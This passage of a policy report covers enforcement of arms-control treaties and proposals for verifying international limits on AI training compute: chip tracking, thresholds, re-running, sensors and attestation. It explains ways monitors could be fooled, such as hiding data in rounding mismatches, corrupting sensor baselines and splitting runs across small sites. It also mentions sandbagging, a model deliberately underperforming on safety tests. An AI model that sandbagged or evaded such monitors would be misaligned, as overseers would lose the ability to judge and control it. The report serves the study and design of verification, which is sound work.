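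Britain took the question to the OPCW's members, none of whom has a veto. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24, more than the required two thirds, to let the organisation itself identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Russia objected that the members were taking over the Security Council's powers. A new OPCW team reported in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks in March 2017. In January 2023 it blamed the air force for the attack on Douma.

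The vote restored the power to name culprits but not the power to punish them. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the OPCW, while Russia blocked tougher measures in the Security Council, as Wasil notes. The United States, Britain and France had already punished Syria themselves by bombing Syrian sites a week after the Douma attack. OPCW investigators had not yet reached the scene, and the OPCW did not name the culprit until almost five years after the bombing.

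Even a slow official finding makes denial harder and gives governments firmer grounds for sanctions. But a report that will appear years later is unlikely to deter a government planning an attack, particularly if an ally can veto the consequences.

### Leaving the treaty

A state can also avoid enforcement by withdrawing. The NPT lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it resumed its withdrawal and announced that it needed to wait only the one remaining day. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council a month later, but the Council imposed no sanctions over the nuclear programme until after North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006.

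North Korea built its plutonium plants while it was a member of the NPT, and nothing in the treaty required it to give them up when it left. Iran has taken the less drastic course of staying in the treaty while closing its main sites to inspectors. This avoids the alarm that a withdrawal would cause, but Iran remains open to findings of non-compliance.

The main penalty for breaking an agreement between the United States and Russia is that the other side may stop complying too. Their last nuclear treaty, New START, limited each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. On 21 February 2023, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. He said it was absurd for Western governments to ask to inspect Russian bomber bases after helping Ukraine attack them. Iran later used a similar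 argument, but its position differed from that of Russia, which had started the war in Ukraine and had thousands of nuclear weapons for protection.

The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data in return. This response was proportionate and needed no other country's vote, but it could not bring the inspectors back. Threatening to withhold data works only if the other side still values the exchange. Both governments said they would stay below the warhead limit, and satellites could still count missile silos, though not the warheads on each missile. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor.

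### Automatic and negotiated penalties

These responses differ mainly in who can start them and who can stop them:

| Response | Who can start it | What can stop it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary UN sanctions | Nine Council members | One permanent member's veto | Syria, 2017 (vetoed) |
| Snapback | One party to the agreement | Nine votes and no veto, to keep sanctions lifted | Iran, 2025 |
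| Loss of rights in the OPCW | Two thirds of members voting | Just over a third of members voting | Syria, 2021 |
| Suspending or leaving a treaty | One party | Nothing in the treaty | New START, 2023 |
| Military attack | One state | Nothing but superior force | Iran, 2025 and 2026 |

Baruch wanted fixed penalties that no government could veto, and snapback came close to providing them. A violator cannot count on an ally on the Security Council to block them. The penalties start automatically once triggered, but a government must still be willing to trigger them. Iran began breaking the nuclear deal's limits in 2019, and Britain, France and Germany waited until 2025 to trigger snapback.

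The three governments had reason to hesitate because snapback restored either all the sanctions or none. Iran had warned in 2015 that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying. Suppose losing Iran's remaining cooperation would harm the three governments by 5, while each new violation harms them by 2. No single violation is worth punishing with snapback, so Iran can commit one after another. If they could instead restore a fifth of the sanctions and suffer a harm of only 1, they would have reason to respond to the first violation. Smaller penalties would also leave them with something to threaten afterwards.

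Negotiated penalties can be adjusted to the violation and give an honest state a chance to explain a mistake, but they are slow, and the violator's allies take part in the negotiation. A sensible compromise would make small penalties automatic, such as a pause in trade benefits when inspectors cannot enter a site, and leave severe ones to a vote. The triggers would need to be facts that are hard to dispute, because otherwise a rival could invent a violation to escape its own obligations. The penalties should also apply to both sides, since the 2015 nuclear agreement gave Iran no protection when the United States left.

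Even an improved snapback would be hard to use against a great power. Snapback worked on Iran because the Security Council had earlier sanctions to restore. The Council has never imposed sanctions on the United States, Russia or China, and each would veto any attempt. An agreement between them would have to rely on penalties that the injured side could impose alone, such as withholding payments or technology, or resuming the activity it had given up.

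## How an AI inspectorate could count chips and training runs

Nuclear inspectors count plutonium and highly enriched uranium, because every bomb needs one or the other. AI has no such ingredient, and its algorithms and trained models are files that anyone with a copy can duplicate. The nearest equivalent is the advanced chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that chips suit this role because large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, and because suppliers can refuse to sell chips.

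Very few companies can make these chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML of the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres.

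In one respect, chips are more like centrifuges than uranium. Chips and centrifuges can each be used for both lawful and forbidden work, and the number of machines determines how fast that work can go. The same chips can run a chatbot for customers one week and train a forbidden model the next.

### Compute thresholds

The size of a training run is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, it takes. The largest known runs take more than 10^26 FLOPs, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A compute threshold is the amount of computation above which a developer must report a run, get approval for it, or not carry it out.

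The European Union set its main threshold at 10^25 FLOP, while American lawmakers have mostly chosen 10^26, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* both show. South Korea also uses 10^26, but ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that a model must also meet other tests, such as being state of the art. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, would count compute from any later training of the same model toward the total.

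| Law or proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Assess and reduce systemic risks | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Report to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Large developers publish a safety framework | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Large developers publish a safety framework | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
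| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26, plus other tests | Manage risks | In force |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Large developers publish a safety framework and pay for audits | Bill |

Treaty drafts go further and would ban training above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27.

These thresholds refer to the total number of operations. CSIS and ZwillGen both describe them as operations per second, but a machine that performed 10^26 operations per second would need about 100 billion chips.

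The thresholds already in law depend on companies' own reports. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. But Ansari found that none of the EU, the United States or Britain had an independent technical way to check the figures developers report, which rival governments would want.

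### How quickly a lawful data centre could break out

Nvidia's H100, a chip that analysts often use as a yardstick, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose it manages 40% of this in practice. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, one chip performs

10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^21 operations

A run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days therefore needs about 32,000 chips. An owner of 320,000 could finish it in nine days.

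Newer chips shorten these times. Nvidia's B200, in wide use by 2026, performs about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second in the same number format. About 14,000 of them could complete the run in 90 days, and 320,000 could do it in four. The B200 runs twice as fast with shorter, less precise numbers, which developers increasingly use for part of their training.

A government could declare a data centre, use it only for lawful work and let inspectors count every chip, yet still be able to train a forbidden model there with nine days of computing. Inspectors who visited monthly, as the IAEA aims to do for separated plutonium, could miss the whole training run. In a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors can take five days to get into the site. The 2015 agreement with Iran allowed up to 89 days between a request for access and the return of sanctions.

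The nine days cover only the main computation. Developers also have to collect data, test their design on smaller runs and turn the result into a usable product. But a government could do most of this preparation lawfully and in advance. The IAEA makes the same assumption when it estimates how fast a state could turn plutonium into bomb parts.

A state could also start from a model just below the limit. If a lawful model took 9 × 10^25 operations, another 10^25 would take it over the limit, and 320,000 H100s could perform those in less than a day. But a model slightly above the limit would be hardly more capable than one slightly below it, and by Nitze's standard a violation matters if it is large enough to give a real advantage. If a real advantage required ten times the permitted computation, 320,000 H100s would need 90 days and the same number of B200s about 40. Inspectors would then have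 more than nine days, but still much less than the year that the 2015 agreement was meant to provide.

Inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing as well as how many there were. Governments could also limit how many chips an owner may link together, much as the 2015 agreement limited Iran's centrifuges. According to Ansari, the 2023 American order required reports on clusters with fast internal networks that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second. That is about 100,000 H100s, enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in a month. A limit about a third as high would stretch the same run to 90 days.

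### Following chips from the factory

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than data centres. It cites an estimate that more than 80% of data centres' electricity goes to work other than AI, and some centres house classified government systems. By contrast, fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could record each chip there and follow it through packaging and sale to the data centre that installs it. Owners would register where they kept their chips, and every sale would require an update.

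Each country would also declare the data centres that house its AI chips. Inspectors would visit, check a random sample of chips against the register and leave cameras to monitor the chips between visits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that security cameras are already standard in data centres, and suggests that inspectors also check new buildings for hidden rooms.

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium powder because inspectors can count them one by one. Suppose a country has declared five million chips and secretly removed 32,000, a few from each site. By the sampling formula nuclear inspectors use, checking about 470 of the declared chips at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. However, a single missing chip would prove little, since chips break and staff replace them. The operator would probably have to keep broken chips until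 inspectors had seen them, or the register would soon list thousands of chips that were missing for innocent reasons.

Chips might eventually report their own location. A server would send a chip a message, and the chip would sign its reply with a secret key. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds would prove that the chip was within about 1,500 km of the server. Scher and Thiergart warn that a government able to extract the key could use it to answer from another device. In 2024 they thought secure versions were at least two years away.

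Chips that companies have already sold would be harder to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes going through several years of manufacturers' and distributors' sales records, with international inspectors checking samples. Smuggled chips may not appear in these records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but had identified the buildings for only 15%. They think investigators could trace many of the remaining chips, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

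If those were all H100s, 3% of them could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. A register that omitted that many chips at the start would continue to omit them.

### Searching for undeclared data centres

A site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much electricity as a small city. Satellites can detect the site's power lines, cooling equipment and waste heat. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* adds that governments could share electricity records more readily than most intelligence.

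Smaller sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten compared detection methods for sites of four sizes, measured in H100 equivalents. The last two columns show how long each site would take to complete a training run at 40% utilisation.

| Chips | Power | If nobody hides the site | If somebody does | 10^26 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but possible | 29 days | 7 hours |
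| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable | May escape detection | 9.5 months | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Unreliable | Likely to escape detection | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive outward signs | Likely to escape detection | 79 years | 9.5 months |

Detection of data centres becomes unreliable somewhere below 10,000 chips. A site with 10,000 chips still needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building, whereas one with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of equipment as a hotel or supermarket. Searching for smaller sites also means checking more candidates, since there are perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW in the world and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

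The evidence for this boundary is thin and comes mainly from one test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. In its sample, the software found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better, particularly if they also have informants, but they would be looking for sites that somebody was trying to hide.

How much a hidden site matters depends on the limit governments set for training runs. If they ban runs above 10^26 operations, a hidden site of 10,000 chips would need most of a year to exceed the limit, and an employee might reveal the site in that time. If they set the limit at 10^24, a site of 1,000 chips could exceed it in a month.

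A cheat might also divide the work among several sites. Google trained its first Gemini models across more than one data centre, and Scher and Thiergart consider a run spread over 20 sites of 5,000 chips each. Each site would use about 6 MW, making it too small for satellites to detect reliably. If splitting the run made it 30% slower, 100,000 H100s would still finish 10^26 operations in about 38 days.

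But twenty secret sites also give inspectors twenty chances to find one. If each site independently has a 10% chance of discovery, inspectors have an 88% chance of finding at least one. If each has only a 2% chance, that falls to 33%. Finding one would expose the cheating if the treaty required governments to declare every site of that size. The American consultants of 1946 used the same reasoning when they made any unauthorised uranium mine a violation in itself.

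### How long a threshold stays useful

The amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little from year to year, but the computation needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut this computation by a factor of three to 60 each year. At the slower rate, a capability that takes 32,000 chips today would take about 3,600 in two years and 400 in four. At the faster rate, it would take about 530 after one year. By the time diplomats finished negotiating, such a capability could no longer require a site large enough for satellites to find.

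The estimates differ so much partly because progress is hard to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for models that match an earlier model's estimated capability with less computation. But two models with similar test scores may not be equally dangerous, and a small model may have gained some of its ability by training on a larger model's answers.

Much of the past improvement may also have depended on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the estimated efficiency gains it covers between 2017 and 2023 to the transformer, a new model design, and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both helped large runs more than small ones. If later gains follow the same pattern, someone with a few hundred hidden chips would get less than the average improvement, and a ban on large runs might itself slow progress.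 The 88% figure is partly an extrapolation, and it covers a period before developers relied heavily on two other ways of improving models.

In reinforcement learning, which follows a model's initial training, the model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Much of the computation goes into generating answers, so from outside it can look like serving customers. A threshold that counted only the initial training would miss this computation, so the wording of the FRONTIER Act matters.

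The other is to let a finished model work longer on each question. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability which takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. This hundredfold reduction is illustrative, not measured. The thresholds Ansari reviewed do not cover the computing a model uses to answer questions. Barnett points out that if dangerous uses need a lot of this computing, only large clusters could run them, and inspectors would already be watching those.

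The simplest answer to these problems is to change the threshold. LawAI's *comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* urge legislators to include a way to update thresholds in the law from the start. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) explains that the European Commission can revise its threshold without new legislation. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. A treaty could go further and cut its limit by two thirds every year to match threefold annual progress in training methods. The chip register would keep working as the limit fell, because it covers each chip individually. Better methods also help the owners of the most chips, so a government that mainly fears a rival's lead could keep monitoring the largest runs.

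The problem with this answer is that the limit would have to fall quickly. If it started at 10^26 and fell by two thirds a year, it would be about 1.2 × 10^24 after four years, and 400 H100s could reach it in 90 days. Inspectors would then be visiting universities and small companies, with little hope of finding a hidden site of that size. If progress were 60-fold a year, the limit would have to reach that level in about 13 months.

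Existing laws are also better suited to raising thresholds than to lowering them. The FRONTIER Act would require a review at least every two years but would let the regulator only raise the threshold. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that another American bill would require a joint resolution of Congress for a new definition. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that France and Germany have pressed for a higher European threshold to spare their companies, and that the Commission had not committed to any change by April 2026. Raising the threshold makes sense if the aim is to regulate only the most advanced models of the day, but it would defeat a treaty meant to keep a particular capability out of everyone's hands.

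A threshold could therefore support such a treaty for a few years, provided governments accounted for nearly all existing chips at the start and agreed in advance how to lower the limit. It could not support one for decades unless efficiency gains slowed sharply. Barnett accepts this and would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Inspectors might check compliance by keeping track of leading researchers and interviewing them regularly, the kind of policing that the consultants of 1946 expected to annoy almost everyone.

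## Checking a data centre's work without learning its secrets

Inspectors can use a register of chips to work out how much computing a data centre could do, but not what it is doing. They need evidence from the computation to learn whether a cluster of linked chips is training a forbidden model, and that computation contains what the owner most wants to protect. A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are a file, so an inspector who copies them has the model, whereas one who sees a centrifuge still has to build it. The data and training methods are nearly as sensitive, because a rival could use them to train a model of its own.

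Warhead inspectors also have to check an object without learning its secrets, and they usually use a sealed instrument that shows only whether the object passes an agreed test. Researchers have proposed a comparable approach for AI, on a much larger scale.

### One scheme from start to finish

Several research groups have designed parts of such a scheme, though nobody has built all of it. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above a certain size, and a company declares that its cluster spent the past three months training a smaller, permitted model.

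The company first commits to a record of the training run. At regular intervals it saves the model's state, along with the data and settings for the next stretch of training. It keeps these files and sends the inspectors a hash of each one, which is a short string of characters computed from the file. Nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash, but changing a single number in the file would produce a different hash. The company therefore cannot secretly rewrite its records once it learns which ones the inspectors want. *SciCheck* (2026) adapts this method to scientific research and reduces the storage needed. The scientist combines the hashes from each stage of training into one, keeps the segments drawn for checking and deletes the rest.

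Devices on the data centre's cables record what goes in and out. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway that hashes all this traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. An optical splitter gives the company a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so it can confirm that they get only the hashes. The gateway also overwrites parts of each message where the company could hide information, and releases messages on a fixed schedule because the company could also encode information in the gaps between them. The company could still run secret work inside the data centre, but it would struggle to get the results out.

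Once the inspectors have the hashes, they pick segments of the run at random. The company sends the files for those segments to a separate facility that both sides guard. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a paper from the American research institute RAND, describes a setup in which the inspectors would supply and run the computers, while the company would control the room, block radio signals and make sure nobody left with a storage device.

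The computers in the facility first check that the files match the hashes. They then load the saved state from the start of a segment, repeat the training steps on the declared data and compare the result with the saved state at the end. If the declaration is accurate, the two match apart from small rounding differences. Only a pass or fail for each segment leaves the building. For 300 segments that amounts to 300 bits, whereas a one-terabyte model contains eight trillion.

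### How many segments to check

The sampling formula from nuclear safeguards applies here too. If 1% of the segments are false, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99^300). If only 0.1% are false, the chance falls to 26%, and inspectors need about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%.

These numbers do not depend on the size of the run. If a run has 100,000 segments, 300 checks repeat 0.3% of the work. For a run of 10^26 operations, about 100 H100 chips could do those checks in 90 days.

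Checks must also detect a forbidden run early enough for inspectors to respond before it ends. Suppose a company with 320,000 H100s secretly uses a tenth of them for a forbidden run of 10^26 operations, which takes 90 days, and hides this with false records. If inspectors check one random segment a day, each check has a one in ten chance of finding a false record. They would have a 95% chance of finding one within 29 days, leaving two months to respond. A company that used all its chips would finish in nine days, but every record from those days would be false, so the first check should expose it.

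### What re-running can miss

The sampling covers only the records that the company supplies. If the company says that 32,000 chips stood idle, inspectors have no segments from those chips to re-run. They would need another way to confirm that the declared work accounts for all the computing, such as measuring how much power the chips used.

A company might also invent saved states that pass the checks even though it never did the training. The RAND paper warns that re-running needs additional tests to catch such forgeries, and lists developing those tests as an open problem.

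Rounding also makes checking harder. Chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different results, so inspectors have to tolerate small mismatches, and a cheat can hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a company serving a chatbot could hide about 0.1 bits in each token, the fragment of text that a model produces at each step. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 busy chips could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days and defeat the main purpose of the gateway.

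Exact re-running would close this gap. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) sets out what an operator would have to record, including the type of chip, the exact weights and how it divided the work among chips. Checking enough samples would then take only tens to hundreds of ordinary processors, however large the data centre. This method covers running finished models, but inspectors would also need to check training.

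### Prototypes of re-running

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a cloud company to train an existing model further. The cloud company records hashes as it works. The customer later picks a block, which covers some of the model's layers over a few training steps, and a secure enclave re-runs it. An enclave is a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to read. Checking a few layers at a time lets the enclave handle models too large to fit inside it.

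*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a review by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), reports that AFTUNE added 11–36% overhead to training. For a model with 14 billion weights, it had to store 179–304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) take a fingerprint of the model at every update and occasionally replay an update. They tested this on models with 100 million to two billion weights. For a model at the top of that range, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

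Governments that really wanted a treaty could probably bear these burdens. The security is less convincing, because both systems guard against dishonest companies or researchers, not hostile states. Jin and colleagues do not analyse attacks on the enclave itself. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot alter a disguised program running on the trainer's own machine, but an intelligence agency might well be able to.

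### Sensors on the chips

Inspectors could use sensors to look for AI training without re-running any work. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded the power, temperature and other readings that Nvidia chips already report. They did this once a second during 1,404 runs of AI training, model serving and unrelated work, and used the readings to build a program to tell the three apart.

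An operator who controls the machine could falsify those readings, so in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped their own probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded five-second traces from 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) also used a probe on an H200, but he recorded only permitted work as a baseline and looked for departures from it, so his monitor needed no examples of cheating.

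| Trial | Hardware | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in sensors on nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false positives, no slowdown | Caught only 43% of training in the hardest disguise |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one chip | 97% accuracy | Caught 48–88% in the hardest disguise, or at least 98% with an extra test |
| Kimpson | Probe on one chip | Found all 188 hidden training episodes, typically after three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours | Fails silently if the operator corrupts the baseline |

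The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28–69%, so a cheat would need more chips or more time, and either would make inspectors more likely to notice.

Corrupting the baseline takes much less effort. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the roughly 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level. The monitor then missed one form of hidden training completely and raised no false alarms that might have warned the inspectors. To prevent this, inspectors would have to make sure the chips were doing only permitted work while they recorded the baseline, which is the problem the sensor is meant to solve.

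The trials are also far smaller than a real data centre. One false alarm in 8.8 hours is low for a single chip, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. Because a large run would use thousands of chips together, inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands at once, but nobody has tested this.

Even a perfect sensor of this kind would show only that a chip was training something. In a data centre that lawfully trains small models, inspectors would still need to re-run computations or use similar checks to learn whether a training run was permitted.

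### Mathematical proof

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a computation followed agreed rules without revealing its input data. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer, so the two sides would not need a jointly guarded facility. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong points out that cryptography can already do this without revealing a model's weights or data.

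Cryptographers can prove what a data centre computed without revealing its secrets, but proving the work takes far longer than doing it. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of a light form of additional training, on models with three to 13 billion weights, takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio held for a large training run, proving 300 of its 100,000 segments would take three times as long as the whole run on the same chips.

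*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids most of this extra computation by proving a property of the finished model, such as its performance on examples an auditor picks. The computation needed for the proof does not grow with the length of the training run. But such a proof cannot show how much computing went into the model, which is what a compute threshold limits. Zero-knowledge proofs so far exist as working prototypes for small tasks, and their use on large training runs is still only a proposal.

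### Six layers of evidence

None of these methods is reliable enough alone. The RAND paper therefore proposes six largely independent layers, so that a cheat who defeats one still has to defeat the others.

| Layer | What it could catch if others fail | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Forbidden work that looks normal from outside the chip | Limited versions deployed, but probably breakable |
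| Network taps | False records from chips whose security somebody has broken | Proposed for this purpose |
| Power and other physical sensors, with re-running | Work that the operator left out of its records | Prototyped on a small scale |
| Whistleblower programmes | Tampering with devices, or a secret data centre | Established in other fields |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions in the operator's story, even if nobody means to reveal them | Established in other fields |
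| National intelligence | Sites and projects that the host government hides | Deployed |

The chip layer relies on attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and sets it to start only with approved software. That software records which code and data the chip used, and the chip signs the record with its key. Inspectors can verify the signature without seeing the data. Attestation gives them the most direct evidence of what the chip computed, but only while the key stays secret.

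Attestation has a poor security record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in such features on its own chips and those of its competitor AMD. In several cases a single researcher with little money has broken the security of a leading company's chips, so a government could probably do so too. The manufacturer usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

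The layers also overlap less than the table suggests. Taps and sensors work only where inspectors have installed them, so neither can reveal an unknown data centre. For those sites, the RAND paper relies on tracking chips from the factory, or on servers that block forbidden work. Neither method would easily cover chips sold before the treaty, so finding them would depend mostly on employees and spies.

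Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* also recommends combining technical checks with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits. Amodo has a commercial interest in verification, since it supplies hardware for such tests and hosted the H200s in both probe trials.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, proposes a simpler classification of approaches into oversight, proof and infrastructure. Roughly, oversight relies on people, such as auditors who examine a company's records. Proof relies on evidence from the computation that others can check for themselves, such as hashes or zero-knowledge proofs. Infrastructure relies on the equipment around the computation, such as secure chips, network taps and trusted facilities.

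Shih and colleagues treat auditors, proofs and sensors as complementary, and each does have limits on its own. An auditor can question a suspicious record but cannot repeat a training run by hand. A proof does not reveal forbidden work that the company runs on other machines, and sensors on those machines cannot be trusted if their maker has rigged them. They acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing before governments could settle on practical arrangements.

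### Who builds the devices

A device that reads all the traffic in a rival's data centre would also be well suited to spying. After UNSCOM's relay stations in Iraq were used for spying, a government has good reason to distrust any equipment its rival supplies. Inspectors have as much reason to distrust equipment supplied by the host.

Inspecting a finished chip may not reveal whether someone has tampered with it. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of chip manufacturing which concluded that no single technique could rule out tampering by a highly capable adversary. Somebody could add a malicious circuit during design, manufacture or packaging.

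The RAND paper suggests that both sides use the same simple, open design for the devices and perhaps develop it together. The host would scan the devices, take a random sample apart and limit how much data they could send. The inspectors would put them in cases that show signs of tampering. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite joint American and Soviet work on verification methods as a precedent. However, precise monitoring might require a device for every chip, and so millions of devices to make and check. One for each rack of servers would be cheaper but would miss more.

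The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose needs no processor that both sides trust, because each side supplies some of the parts and watches the signals leaving the other's parts. The idea is promising because an optical splitter is much easier to understand than a modern chip. When the gateway needs a random number, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. The gateway exists only as a design so far, though its designers think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

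To repeat the work exactly, the re-running facility may need the same kind of chip as the host. If the host's country made that chip, it could contain a circuit that makes false results pass. The host could instead rewrite its code for the inspectors' own chips, but then the results would match only approximately. Inspectors could also imitate the host's chip in software. One expert told RAND's researchers that this takes around 10,000 times as much computing, so it would suit only very small samples.

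Some proposals go beyond monitoring and would make chips stop working unless they regularly received a new licence. This would make hidden chips useless, but whoever issued the licences could shut down a rival's data centres in a crisis. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown would reduce the danger, but a country whose economy depended on the chips might still refuse to take the risk.

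### What employees could reveal

People who work on a secret project can expose it without any new technology, as defectors did with the Soviet biological weapons programme. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection among the main ways to verify claims about AI, and warns that companies' own reports cannot replace outside checks.

A whistleblower can recognise a false claim only if he knows what his employer told the inspectors, so the RAND paper suggests letting employees see some of the company's claims in confidence. Inspectors would also meet employees regularly and in person. If everyone attends, a meeting does not reveal who has complained. The programme could offer rewards and accept anonymous reports, but only about treaty violations, so that it did not become a channel for trade secrets.

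OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each person who knew of a violation had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94% with 287 people and 18% with 20. A government planning to cheat would therefore keep the group small, choose loyal people and watch them closely. AI may make this easier by doing more of the engineering, although someone would still have to build and maintain the data centre.

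Interviews may help expose a violation even when nobody is willing to report it, because people who are lying may contradict each other. How often this would work is unknown, and a government could coach its staff. Still, inspectors could start interviewing long before engineers had finished the taps and sensors, and anyone who wanted to tamper with those devices would need accomplices, who might reveal it.

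### How long it would take

In the Oxford University report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude that states cannot yet verify detailed rules on what data centres compute. They think states could do so after five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. States would need to install special-purpose verification devices in data centres and build at least one data centre that both sides had verified, where they could run confidential checks. Rules on AI in weapons would remain hard to verify even after five years, since armies would not want inspectors examining the software in their drones.

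This forecast is more credible because it rests on assumptions that make the problem harder. Harack and colleagues assumed that developers could spread training across many small sites with little loss, that training methods would improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work that a treaty might have to cover. But the forecast is still a judgement about devices that nobody has yet built or attacked at full scale.

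Even if the computing needed for a given capability fell only threefold a year, a model that takes 32,000 chips today would take about 130 in five years, when the devices would be ready. The RAND paper acknowledges that verification cannot hold back a particular capability indefinitely. It proposes monitoring the most advanced models so that governments can learn about new dangers and prepare defences before smaller developers catch up.

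### A verified model may still be dangerous

Even if inspectors know exactly how a company trained its model, they still do not know whether the model is safe. The amount of computing used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so a model well below a computing limit might still help someone make a weapon.

Inspectors could test the model itself in the trusted facility. They would not see the company's weights, and the company would not see their questions, so it could not prepare the model for them. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests of this kind in a pilot with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and OpenMined, a group that makes privacy software. The pilot relied on security features that chips already have, so it shares the weaknesses of those features.

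The harder problem is choosing the tests. A model may pass because the questions missed a dangerous ability, or because it deliberately performed badly, known as sandbagging, which Harack and colleagues list as an open challenge. Companies may also add tools or further training after a test, so inspectors would have to confirm that the model in use was the one they had examined. Hashes and attestation can help with that, but rival governments would still have to agree on which abilities to forbid and what score counts as safe before the inspectors' verdict meant anything.

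## Proposed international bodies for AI

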